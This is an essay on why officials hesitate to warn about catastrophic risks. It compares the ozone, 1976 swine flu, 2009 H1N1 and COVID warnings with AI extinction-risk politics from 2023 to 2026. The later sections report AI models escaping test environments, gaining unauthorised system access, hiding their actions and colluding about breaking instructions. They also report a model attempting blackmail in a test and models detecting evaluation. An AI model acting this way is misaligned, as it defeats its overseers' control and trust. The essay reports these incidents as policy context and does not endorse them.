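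Survey answers may also overstate what people would do. The 69 percent who tell a pollster that they would give up 1 percent of their income don't have to do it. A negotiator who guesses that only 37 percent would may be wrong about what people say but closer to what they would do. Similarly, the many Americans who tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but leave it out of their main concerns, may be less willing to act than their answers suggest.

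Correcting people's beliefs about others has not done much either. In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, telling participants the true figures had some effect on their stated willingness to donate, but none on what they gave. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covers 11 countries, where people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Giving them the real numbers was largely ineffective, apart from a very slight rise in willingness to voice a pro-climate opinion, which was too small to be sure of. Willingness to speak is the outcome that matters for a silent official, so corrections might still help, but sharing polling numbers is unlikely to change a parliament much.

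### How AI differs

Rowland and Hansen warned about changes that people could measure. Scientists had been recording ozone over Antarctica with the same kind of instrument since the 1950s, so when the readings fell, there was little to dispute except the cause. Temperature records did the same for global warming, but took longer. No instrument measures how close the world is to losing control of AI. People dispute how well tests of today's systems indicate that risk, and human extinction can't be tracked as a trend.

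The break-in at Hugging Face is AI's closest equivalent so far to the ozone hole. Like the hole, it was unexpected, alarmed people who had never thought about the subject, and gave officials an event to cite. But the hole was an early instance of the harm that Molina and Rowland had predicted, a loss of ozone, whereas in the break-in AI agents did what nobody wanted and people stopped them. A worried official can look at these facts and see the first step towards catastrophe, while a calm one sees a security failure that engineers dealt with.

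The ozone layer thinned and is now slowly recovering, and each decade of delay on climate makes the damage worse without ending the chance to act. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no such chance. If officials wait for evidence as clear as the 1985 ozone measurement, they might get it too late to use. Sceptics reply that someone could make the same argument about a danger that doesn't exist.

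Industry's role in the AI debate is almost the opposite of its role in the ozone debate. CFC makers spent a decade saying there was no danger, and an official who repeated Rowland's warning faced opposition from every manufacturer. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from inside the companies, so critics can accuse an official who repeats them of falling for industry hype, a charge nobody could have made against Rowland's supporters.

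Finally, the comparison is based on two warnings that proved right. In 1976 a sensible official could have read about Rowland's zeal and his retracted figures and concluded that he was a crank. That would have been wrong, but the official couldn't have known it from the ridicule. Many scientists whose colleagues stopped inviting them to speak were mistaken, and few people remember them.

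## Pandemic warnings: the price of false and missed alarms

Because the ozone and climate warnings proved right, some of the people who stayed quiet look worse than they deserve. Pandemic warnings have gone wrong in both directions. In 1976 American officials tried to vaccinate the whole country against a flu that never came. This was a false alarm, a warning of harm that doesn't come. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that turned out much milder than many experts had expected. In early 2020 a doctor in China and a senior health official in the United States got into trouble for warning about a coronavirus that went on to kill millions. This came close to being a missed alarm, a harm that comes without an adequate warning.

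### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, found swine flu in four of the men, including him. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, uses files and interviews to piece together what officials did next. They finished the study in 1978 for the health secretary, Joseph Califano.

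Officials had good reasons to worry. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Scientists believed that a virus of the same type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Many experts also thought that pandemics came in cycles. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just written in the *New York Times* that one arrived every eleven years, a rule he drew from 1946, 1957 and 1968. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) pointed out that decades had since passed without one.

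The evidence from the camp was thin. The Army's investigators found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then head of the federal institute for infectious disease research, puts the number infected at about 200 and describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths. Nobody found the virus spreading in nearby towns, at other camps or abroad.

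CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't argue about the numbers in the meeting. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days after that the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". The claims became more certain as each official tried to persuade the next.

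CDC's staff had worried from the start about overstating the danger. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that if no pandemic came, people would accuse the agency of wasting money and "crying wolf". If one did come, people who couldn't get a shot would be furious. The staff still favoured vaccinating everybody, because they believed in preventing disease. They also had reason to fear being blamed for doing too little. One colleague asked Sencer to imagine how it would sound if officials had made the vaccine and left it in the refrigerator while people died. An aide to President Gerald Ford saw Sencer's memo as "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if Ford said no.

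One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make officials stop and store the vaccine instead of using it. He got no answer at the meeting. CDC staff had already dismissed a stockpile, reasoning that air travellers would spread the flu across the country faster than clinics could respond.

Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress gave it $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after their shots, and nine states suspended vaccination for a few days. CDC had expected coincidental deaths, since old people die every day, but hadn't prepared the public for them. By mid-December more than 40 million Americans had had the shot, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. That autumn doctors found one case of swine flu they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

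The vaccine did some harm. People who had it were about eleven times as likely as others to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination.

Sencer lost his job partly because officials thought swine flu had made him less effective, though they had other reasons, including his ten years in the post. Califano, who had taken over the health department under President Jimmy Carter in January 1977, wanted a new team, and his deputy told Sencer on 4 February that the department would replace him. Three days later the news leaked while Sencer was at a televised meeting about flu vaccine. Califano took him aside to talk in full view of reporters, who concluded that Califano had sacked him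 on the spot. A leading epidemiologist complained that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health who had backed the programme, also left, though a new administration would probably have replaced him anyway.

### The probability that justifies a warning

The 1976 officials could have worked out how likely a pandemic had to be before vaccination made sense, with a formula much like Huw Price's for deciding when a danger is worth looking into. Call the cost of a false alarm F, and call M the extra cost of missing a real danger compared with warning about it. If p is the chance that the danger is real, silence costs p × M on average and a warning costs (1 − p) × F. Warning is the better choice whenever

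p > F / (F + M).

If a missed alarm costs 99 times as much as a false one, officials should warn at anything above 1 percent.

If all 200 million Americans had had the shot, Guillain-Barré syndrome would have killed about 100 people. Suppose vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a real pandemic, an invented figure that is small beside the toll of 1918. Counting only lives, a false alarm (F) would then have meant 100 deaths and a missed alarm (M) a net 9,900, so vaccinating everybody was right if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 percent. The advisers whose private estimates fell between 2 and 20 percent were all above that threshold, even allowing for a side effect they didn't know about.

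Alexander's question changes the answer. If officials had made the vaccine, waited for a second outbreak, and still saved 8,000 of the 10,000 lives, vaccinating early would have saved only 2,000 more people in a pandemic, while still causing 100 deaths if none came. The chance of a pandemic needed to justify vaccinating early would then rise to about 5 percent. That is within the advisers' range, so the right decision depended on odds they never discussed, and on how fast the states could have worked. Some sceptics in the states said afterwards that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which CDC's staff would have thought far too slow.

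Neustadt and Fineberg favoured something like Alexander's plan. Their closing chapter, *Reflections*, recommends making the vaccine at the first hint of a deadly flu and injecting it only after some agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a set size. They also wanted officials to give numerical estimates. Sencer and Cooper had been proud of refusing to, because they thought a guess stated as a number was unscientific and would mislead the public.

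The formula also shows how an official's private interests can distort the decision. The points in this table are invented, and each row has its own scale.

| Whose costs | False alarm | Missed alarm | Warn if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| An official who expects ridicule soon, and shared blame later | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| An official whose written advice would leak | 2 | 98 | 2% |

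An official in the second row will keep quiet about a danger that has a 50 percent chance of being real, even though the public would want to hear about it at 1 percent. People with private fears about AI are usually in this position. The 1976 officials were nearer the third row. Sencer's memo warned of the danger in writing, so anyone who turned him down would have had to explain why if the flu came. Written advice seems to do a lot to counter the fear of looking foolish, but it can also push officials to act on weak evidence.

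Officials' fear of overstating a risk is sound judgement when it is in proportion to the harm a false alarm would do to the public. It was reasonable to hesitate before vaccinating 200 million people, because the injections carried a risk and waiting was possible, but it would have been much less reasonable to hesitate before telling people about the swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix. Similarly, a speech about losing control of AI would do the public very little harm if it proved wrong, while a worldwide ban on advanced AI could do a great deal. An official can therefore sensibly give the speech even if the probability of losing control is too low to justify the ban.

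### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 a new H1N1 flu, also called swine flu, appeared in North America. WHO moved to Phase 6, its highest alert, that June. Governments bought huge amounts of vaccine before it became clear that most people who caught the virus would not need hospital care.

A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) of "unjustified fears" and the waste of large sums of public money. Manufacturing Chemist's *PACE calls for changes based on H1N1 pandemic review* (2010) quotes the text as finding "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overrated" how serious the pandemic was. Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, had led the inquiry. IP-Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010) reported that the *British Medical Journal* had meanwhile found financial conflicts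 of interest among WHO's advisers. Critics now suspected not only that WHO had misjudged the threat but that it had frightened people to enrich vaccine makers.

WHO's answer came from a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the study of 1976. Its report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), argues that critics can fairly judge a warning only by what people knew at the time. Planners had spent a decade preparing for a bird flu that killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections. Early figures for the new virus were also frightening. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. As late as August 2009, a panel of scientists advising the American president said that 30,000 to 90,000 people in the United States could die, which was about five times too high. Governments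 had already had to order their vaccine by then.

The committee also pointed out that the pandemic wasn't mild for everyone. In the United States, 87 percent of deaths were among people under 65, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in an ordinary flu season. The committee found no sign that companies had influenced WHO, which had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. The committee wasn't fully independent of WHO, because the director-general had proposed it and it met at WHO's headquarters. But it held public hearings, and Flynn was among the people it interviewed.

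Its criticisms of WHO are the most useful part for anyone thinking about warnings. WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how widely a disease had spread, but one of its web pages described "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". When critics noticed, WHO changed the page without saying so. It also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret for over a year and cut back its press conferences after declaring Phase 6. Much of the anger therefore came from behaviour that would have looked bad whether or not the flu was severe. WHO could have warned people just as early and given Flynn much less to attack if it had done so openly and explained that the severity was uncertain.

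CIDRAP's *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* reports that Fineberg was struck by the gap between health officials, who mostly thought the response had gone well, and the critics who testified. Many governments told his committee that it is better to err on the side of safety when the danger is serious. Health officials therefore seem to have a much lower threshold for raising an alarm than the politicians who judge them afterwards.

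### Wuhan and Washington, 2020

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at a public hospital in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 he told former classmates in a private chat that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, a deadly lung disease that had spread in 2003. The cause was a new relative of the SARS virus, so he was right about the danger despite getting that detail wrong. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. He caught the virus at work and died on 7 February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised in March. Li was not an official, and he had been trying to protect his friends rather than alert the public. His case is one of coercion, because a colleague who kept quiet after hearing of it would have feared the police far more than ridicule.

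Nancy Messonnier ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases and was the agency's main spokesperson on the new coronavirus. On 25 February 2020 she told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that disruption to everyday life "may be severe". She also described how she was preparing her own family. By mid-March the virus was spreading widely across the country.

In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021), Messonnier said she had heard that President Trump was unhappy with the briefing. Within a few days she had separate phone calls of about ten minutes with Robert Redfield, CDC's director, and Alex Azar, the health secretary. Her testimony doesn't include what they said, because a government lawyer claimed that the conversations were privileged. She remembered Azar as serious rather than angry. She also remembered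 being upset afterwards, but couldn't explain why she was upset without revealing what he had said.

Accounts of what followed Messonnier's warning differ. According to a news summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Messonnier, Birx Detail Political Interference In Coronavirus Response* (2021), it angered Trump and led to fewer media appearances for CDC. CNN's *Probe's evidence shows Trump team's interference with CDC during pandemic* reported that the administration had prevented CDC officials from speaking directly to the public. Messonnier herself said that the process for approving briefings changed after 25 February, but that nobody told her to tone down her language and she knew of no move to discipline her. She said her role shrank because the White House took over public communication. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Redfield told Congress in June 2020 that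 Messonnier "has not been sidelined".

She had left CDC by the time she testified, so she had less reason to protect the people involved, although a government lawyer was listening. The milder version may well be accurate. But CDC held no briefings of its own between 9 March and 12 June, during the worst months of the first wave, and any health official could see that this gap began shortly after the agency's best-known warning. That could discourage a colleague from speaking plainly about the next danger, even without proof that the two were connected.

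Messonnier's trouble came from the urgency that made her warning effective. She had told the public to prepare in earlier briefings without much effect, so for 25 February she and her team made the message personal to convey urgency. That afternoon Azar and another CDC leader held a second briefing, which in her view covered many of the same facts with less urgency. She had also unknowingly understated the danger by telling reporters that there was no community spread yet. She now believes the virus was already spreading undetected.

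The president's anger doesn't look like ridicule. She didn't know why he was angry, and worries about the economy or his re-election would explain it as well as a belief that she was being silly. Her case is better evidence about superiors who dislike bad news than about the fear of seeming fringe.

### Did earlier false alarms slow anyone down?

There is very little evidence that officials were slow in 2020 because they remembered 1976 or 2009. Messonnier gave a different explanation for the early weeks, saying that China was providing incomplete information and that the first American cases had infected nobody beyond their own families, which gave CDC "a false sense of security".

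On 11 March 2020, when WHO's director-general finally called the outbreak a pandemic, he said that careless use of the word could cause unreasonable fear. He may have been thinking of the Council of Europe's criticism of WHO over swine flu. But any head of WHO might have said the same, and WHO had already declared an international emergency six weeks earlier.

Health officials kept warning after each embarrassment, so the memory of a false alarm does not seem to have silenced them for decades. In 2005 American senators and newspapers were again talking about a coming flu pandemic, and in 2009 governments that knew about the 1976 swine flu false alarm still bought vaccine for millions of people.

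There is better evidence of caution soon after a false alarm. In January 1977, a month after the swine flu programme stopped, CDC asked the states whether they would offer the remaining vaccine again. Almost all said they would give the combined vaccine, which also covered an ordinary strain of flu, to people at high risk, but only a few would consider an active public campaign. That spring federal advisers went back to leaving flu vaccine to private companies, and an epidemic of a strain they hadn't expected followed. Caution may have been correct both times, since swine flu had vanished and the vaccine could cause paralysis, so even this evidence doesn't show whether officials were cautious out of embarrassment or good sense.

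### Saving credibility for the next warning

The serious argument for holding back is that speaking up now can reduce influence later, as Morris modelled. It applies to whole agencies too. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that before 1976 CDC was almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted completely. That trust gave Sencer enormous influence, and he used it to warn of a pandemic that his own advisers thought unlikely. *Reflections* predicts that people would accuse CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. On this view, an official who keeps quiet about a 5 percent danger may be better able to protect people from a 50 percent danger later.

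The threshold formula can include lost credibility. In the public's figures, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 99. If a false alarm makes people 20 percentage points less likely to heed the next warning, and there is a 10 percent chance of an equally bad danger while they still remember it, the lost credibility adds about 2 units of harm and raises the threshold from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If the second danger were certain and half the audience stopped listening, the threshold would be 34 percent. Protecting credibility is therefore a good reason to keep quiet about unlikely dangers, but it can hardly justify silence from an official who thinks disaster is more likely than not, unless she expects several more disasters or a much worse one.

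It also works in both directions. An agency that says nothing before a catastrophe loses credibility too, and it probably loses more.

Most research on whether false alarms make people stop listening has looked at weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign of the effect after two hurricanes in 1996 that led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but struck North Carolina. Residents mostly didn't give the false alarm as a reason for staying put. People seem to forgive an evacuation order when they could see that the storm was real before it turned away, perhaps because they understood why officials had been worried.

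Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment published in 2015. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. More false alarms made people trust the advice less, but reducing the number slightly made little difference. Giving people the probability of frost along with the advice helped more. If that holds for pandemics, Sencer and Cooper were wrong to think that numbers would mislead the public. An official who says there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic hasn't raised a false alarm if no pandemic follows, although some newspapers will report it as one.

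In 1976, after the deaths in Pittsburgh, polls showed that fewer people intended to be vaccinated, but the number who got a shot rose from 2.4 million that week to 6.4 million in the second week of November, as more states started their programs.

Warnings about AI are harder to learn from than warnings about tornadoes or pandemics. People in tornado country get several warnings a year and find out within the hour whether each was right, while an official who warns about AI may wait decades. She also has no past AI catastrophe to point to, as health officials had the 1918 flu. The closest she can come to a track record is to do what Alexander asked of CDC and say in advance which findings would make her more or less worried. If AI systems then stopped deceiving their overseers in tests and she publicly lowered her estimate of the risk, it would be harder to accuse her of crying wolf.

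## How the silence weakened between 2023 and 2026

In May 2023, two months after the laughter in the White House briefing room, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* about the same danger. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preface, it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The Center wanted to make this easier by creating "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures shared the worry.

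Something is common knowledge when many people know it and each of them knows that the others know it. A researcher who confides in ten colleagues one at a time may learn that all ten are worried, but none of the ten learns about the other nine. Everyone who reads a public list of names learns about all the others at once. Such a list counters pluralistic ignorance, and it also lets people who are waiting for others to speak count how many have.

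The 22-word sentence leaves out nearly everything that experts argue about, such as how likely extinction is, how it would happen and what governments should do. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on the specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The same summary describes the letter as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously shared their concerns only in private. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

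### What the signatures gave officials

A few current and former officials signed, including Representative Ted Lieu, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. Quoting the sentence was easier than signing it, because officials could attribute the warning to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic without having to defend it themselves.

The names of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk became more useful to campaigners over time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and mentioned no Nobel laureates. Two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won Nobel Prizes in October 2024. Campaigners could then say that Nobel Prize winners had warned of extinction, as ControlAI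 did in the text that British lawmakers signed. The argument was the same, but a backbencher could now cite the signatories to constituents who had never heard of the Turing Award.

Hinton won his Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Hassabis won his for predicting protein structures. Neither prize is evidence that its winner can forecast whether AI will cause human extinction, although both men know far more about AI than legislators do.

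### Sunak's careful wording

The British government had mentioned the danger in writing before the Center's statement came out. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government published a joint statement in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The risks they discussed ranged from disinformation to "existential threats", according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. A commenter there objected that the phrase came from the joint statement and that nobody had quoted Sunak using it. Six days after the meeting, Sunak shared the Center's sentence on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

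Other leaders then repeated the sentence in their speeches. In her annual address that September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated its warning and called for a global panel on AI like the one on climate change, according to ANSA (2023).

Sunak went furthest on 26 October 2023, a few days before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He read out the Center's sentence and immediately softened it by saying that people didn't need to lose sleep over this, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

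Sunak spoke very carefully, and The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) still suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. But in the same speech he announced the world's first AI safety institute, which he went on to set up. The joke seems to have been about the only harm he suffered for raising the subject. A prime minister can risk mockery more easily than a junior minister, who would need Downing Street's permission to give such a speech.

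### The backlash of 2025

By February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the third of these summits, the mood had changed. Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing" about it. That August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Officials in the administration who privately worried about losing control of AI now had superiors who used "doomer" as an insult for people with that worry.

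Members of Congress answer to voters and party leaders, not to Sacks, and they kept talking about AI risks. Raja Krishnamoorthi opened the June 2025 House hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to follow human values. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described the risks of AI that automates AI research and the danger of China getting there first. Babby (2025), in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, advised anyone who explains AI to policymakers in Washington to watch the full video of the hearing.

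Another Republican, Neal Dunn of Florida, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested that safety testing might reduce such problems. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, in the account Zvi relays.

*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky's publicity site for their book, collects politicians' remarks. One American lawmaker, objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The lawmaker was making an ordinary argument about states' rights, but used a comparison that two years earlier had been a way to dismiss the danger of AI.

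In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement that went much further than the Center's. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

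The best-known officials on this list had left office, which fits the idea that people speak more freely when they have no promotion to protect. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this time. A worried senator could still cite Hinton in favour of a ban, but could no longer say that the companies agreed. Almost eleven months passed before a prominent American politician called for an outright ban.

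### Counting members of Congress

In early 2023, only a handful of members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. By the middle of 2026, the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, counted 40, or about 7 percent of Congress. They were 18 Republicans, 21 Democrats and, presumably, Bernie Sanders, an independent.

CeSIA's head, who cites the count, says it has doubled roughly every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period. If four members had spoken by early 2023, doubling at that pace would have taken the count past the entire membership of Congress by mid-2026. Growth from four to 40 over that time means doubling about once a year, so the faster pace can only describe a recent stretch.

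The count has other limits. It includes members who mention AGI only because they want America to build it before China does. It also records who has ever spoken, so it can't fall unless members leave Congress, and it would miss a retreat like the one in Paris. The AI Policy Network, which keeps the count, has an interest in the result and helped to prompt some of the remarks. Legis1 describes the network's lobbying to raise awareness of "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Mark Beall, who runs the network's government affairs, was a witness at the June 2025 hearing and sat on the panel that Eli Crane questioned in April 2026.

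An independent AI-assisted search, published in January 2026 and carried by LessWrong (Curated & Popular), still gave a similar picture. It found about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes another database of members' statements and concludes that views now largely follow party lines. The two findings are compatible because Democrats and Republicans are about equally ready to mention powerful AI but disagree about whether to regulate it.

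### July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents had also tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it broke their instructions.

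On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders cited the break-in at Hugging Face and argued that it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

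His story, as Mills (2026) reported it in *Scoop*, was less dramatic than his posts. He had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would, because he thought companies that feel they have to race will cut corners. He found the word "doom" "kind of silly" but took the danger behind it seriously.

Evan Hubinger then endorsed the warning and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* credits him with making the story "vastly more explosive", because he leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI aligned with human wishes. He also said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, agreed in public. So did Paul Christiano, whose appointment NIST staff had reportedly resisted two years earlier and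 who had just joined OpenAI's board.

Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Millions of people now heard such warnings for the first time, and many were startled that the people building AI talked this way at work.

Members of both parties responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call a special session. Casar called it "an emergency". Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology and had attacked earlier AI regulation as a gift to China, discussed legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on the daytime television show *The View*, BNN Bloomberg reported.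 Josh Hawley demanded details of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Moran wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" policy and said AI needed to flourish.

Emil Michael, at the Pentagon, compared the warnings to a fear of data centres and of change. He thought competition between companies and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns. Four days later he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

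Johnson said the fears were overstated. He thought the companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he and Trump planned to summon AI leaders to the White House, and that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly lunch on 15 September. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson used them for a bill on data centres.

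Thom Tillis of North Carolina was one of the few Republicans to push back on the word "hoax", and he was about to retire from the Senate. Morris's model of advisers protecting their reputations predicts this. One senator isn't enough to confirm the model, and Tillis wasn't a radical, since he wanted the industry to write the first rules itself.

### The midterms and the Qiushi essay

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few races outside some local ones. Still, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those favouring safety rules did well. A legislator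 would conclude from these results that supporting AI regulation is politically safe, but would learn very little about whether mentioning extinction is, because hardly anyone campaigned on it.

That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

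The essay differs from earlier cases in which officials found the courage to speak. An American senator who talks about extinction could face mockery and perhaps a primary challenge. Chinese officials have to worry about departing from the party's line, and the consequences can be much worse, as Li Wenliang's case in Wuhan showed. Once *Qiushi* has printed a view, repeating it is safe and may even help a career. Speeches about AI risk by Chinese officials after November 2026 will therefore be weaker evidence of what those officials privately believe than the same speeches would have been before.

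The essay may reflect real concern among China's leaders, a wish to shape international rules, or both. For officials elsewhere, it weakens the most common argument for inaction, that China would never slow down. It doesn't refute that argument, because a journal article doesn't commit China to anything.

### Four explanations for the change

Four things could have made officials more willing to speak, and each would lead us to expect a different starting time and different officials to go first.

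| Explanation | When officials should speak up | Who should speak first |
|---|---|---|
| AI got better | Gradually, with jumps after impressive new models | Members who follow the technology |
| AI caused visible incidents | Soon after the public hears of one | Members responsible for security |
| Insiders gave up money to speak | Once the sacrifice is known | Members who had suspected hype |
| Officials saw colleagues speak | In bursts, after someone they trust | Members with the least to lose, then their allies |

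Better AI is the best explanation for the slow rise in the number of members willing to discuss AGI. That number grew from a handful to 40 over three years of steady improvement, and nearly all of the growth came before the incidents of July 2026. The improvement also gradually weakened the charge that AI risks were science fiction. Coxon gave the example of a model that can tell when people are testing it, which he called "just a daily fact" of his work. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that this had woken up Congress, which had paid little attention to AI since a series of closed briefings for senators in the previous Congress. CeSIA's head found the ministers' advisers he met in that period much less alert to AI.

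Changes in AI's capabilities can't explain why officials in Paris dropped the subject in early 2025, because AI hadn't become less capable. They also can't explain how quickly the speeches came in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president said might qualify as AGI. If capability drove the speeches, the rush should have started then, but it started on the 8th, and members talked about Coxon.

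The July incidents seem to have mattered. Sanders and Hawley both cited the Hugging Face break-in, and LaCasse found lawmakers of both parties floating proposals because of incidents like it. But about seven weeks passed between the news and the rush, partly because of the summer recess and partly because few voters had heard of the break-in by August, as Engagious found in its dial tests. An incident that voters haven't heard of does little to protect an official from seeming fringe. The break-in still helped when Coxon's posts appeared, because he and anyone who agreed with him could point to it.

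Insiders' willingness to give up money probably wasn't what persuaded officials, although somebody who loses by speaking is hard to accuse of selling something. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, and told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." But Mills's story appeared on the evening of 9 September. Luna, Sanders and Casar had responded earlier that day or before, when they could have known only that he had quit. Hubinger and Marks, whose support did much to spread the warning, kept their jobs. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, and after four months he had much less to give up than people who had stayed for years.

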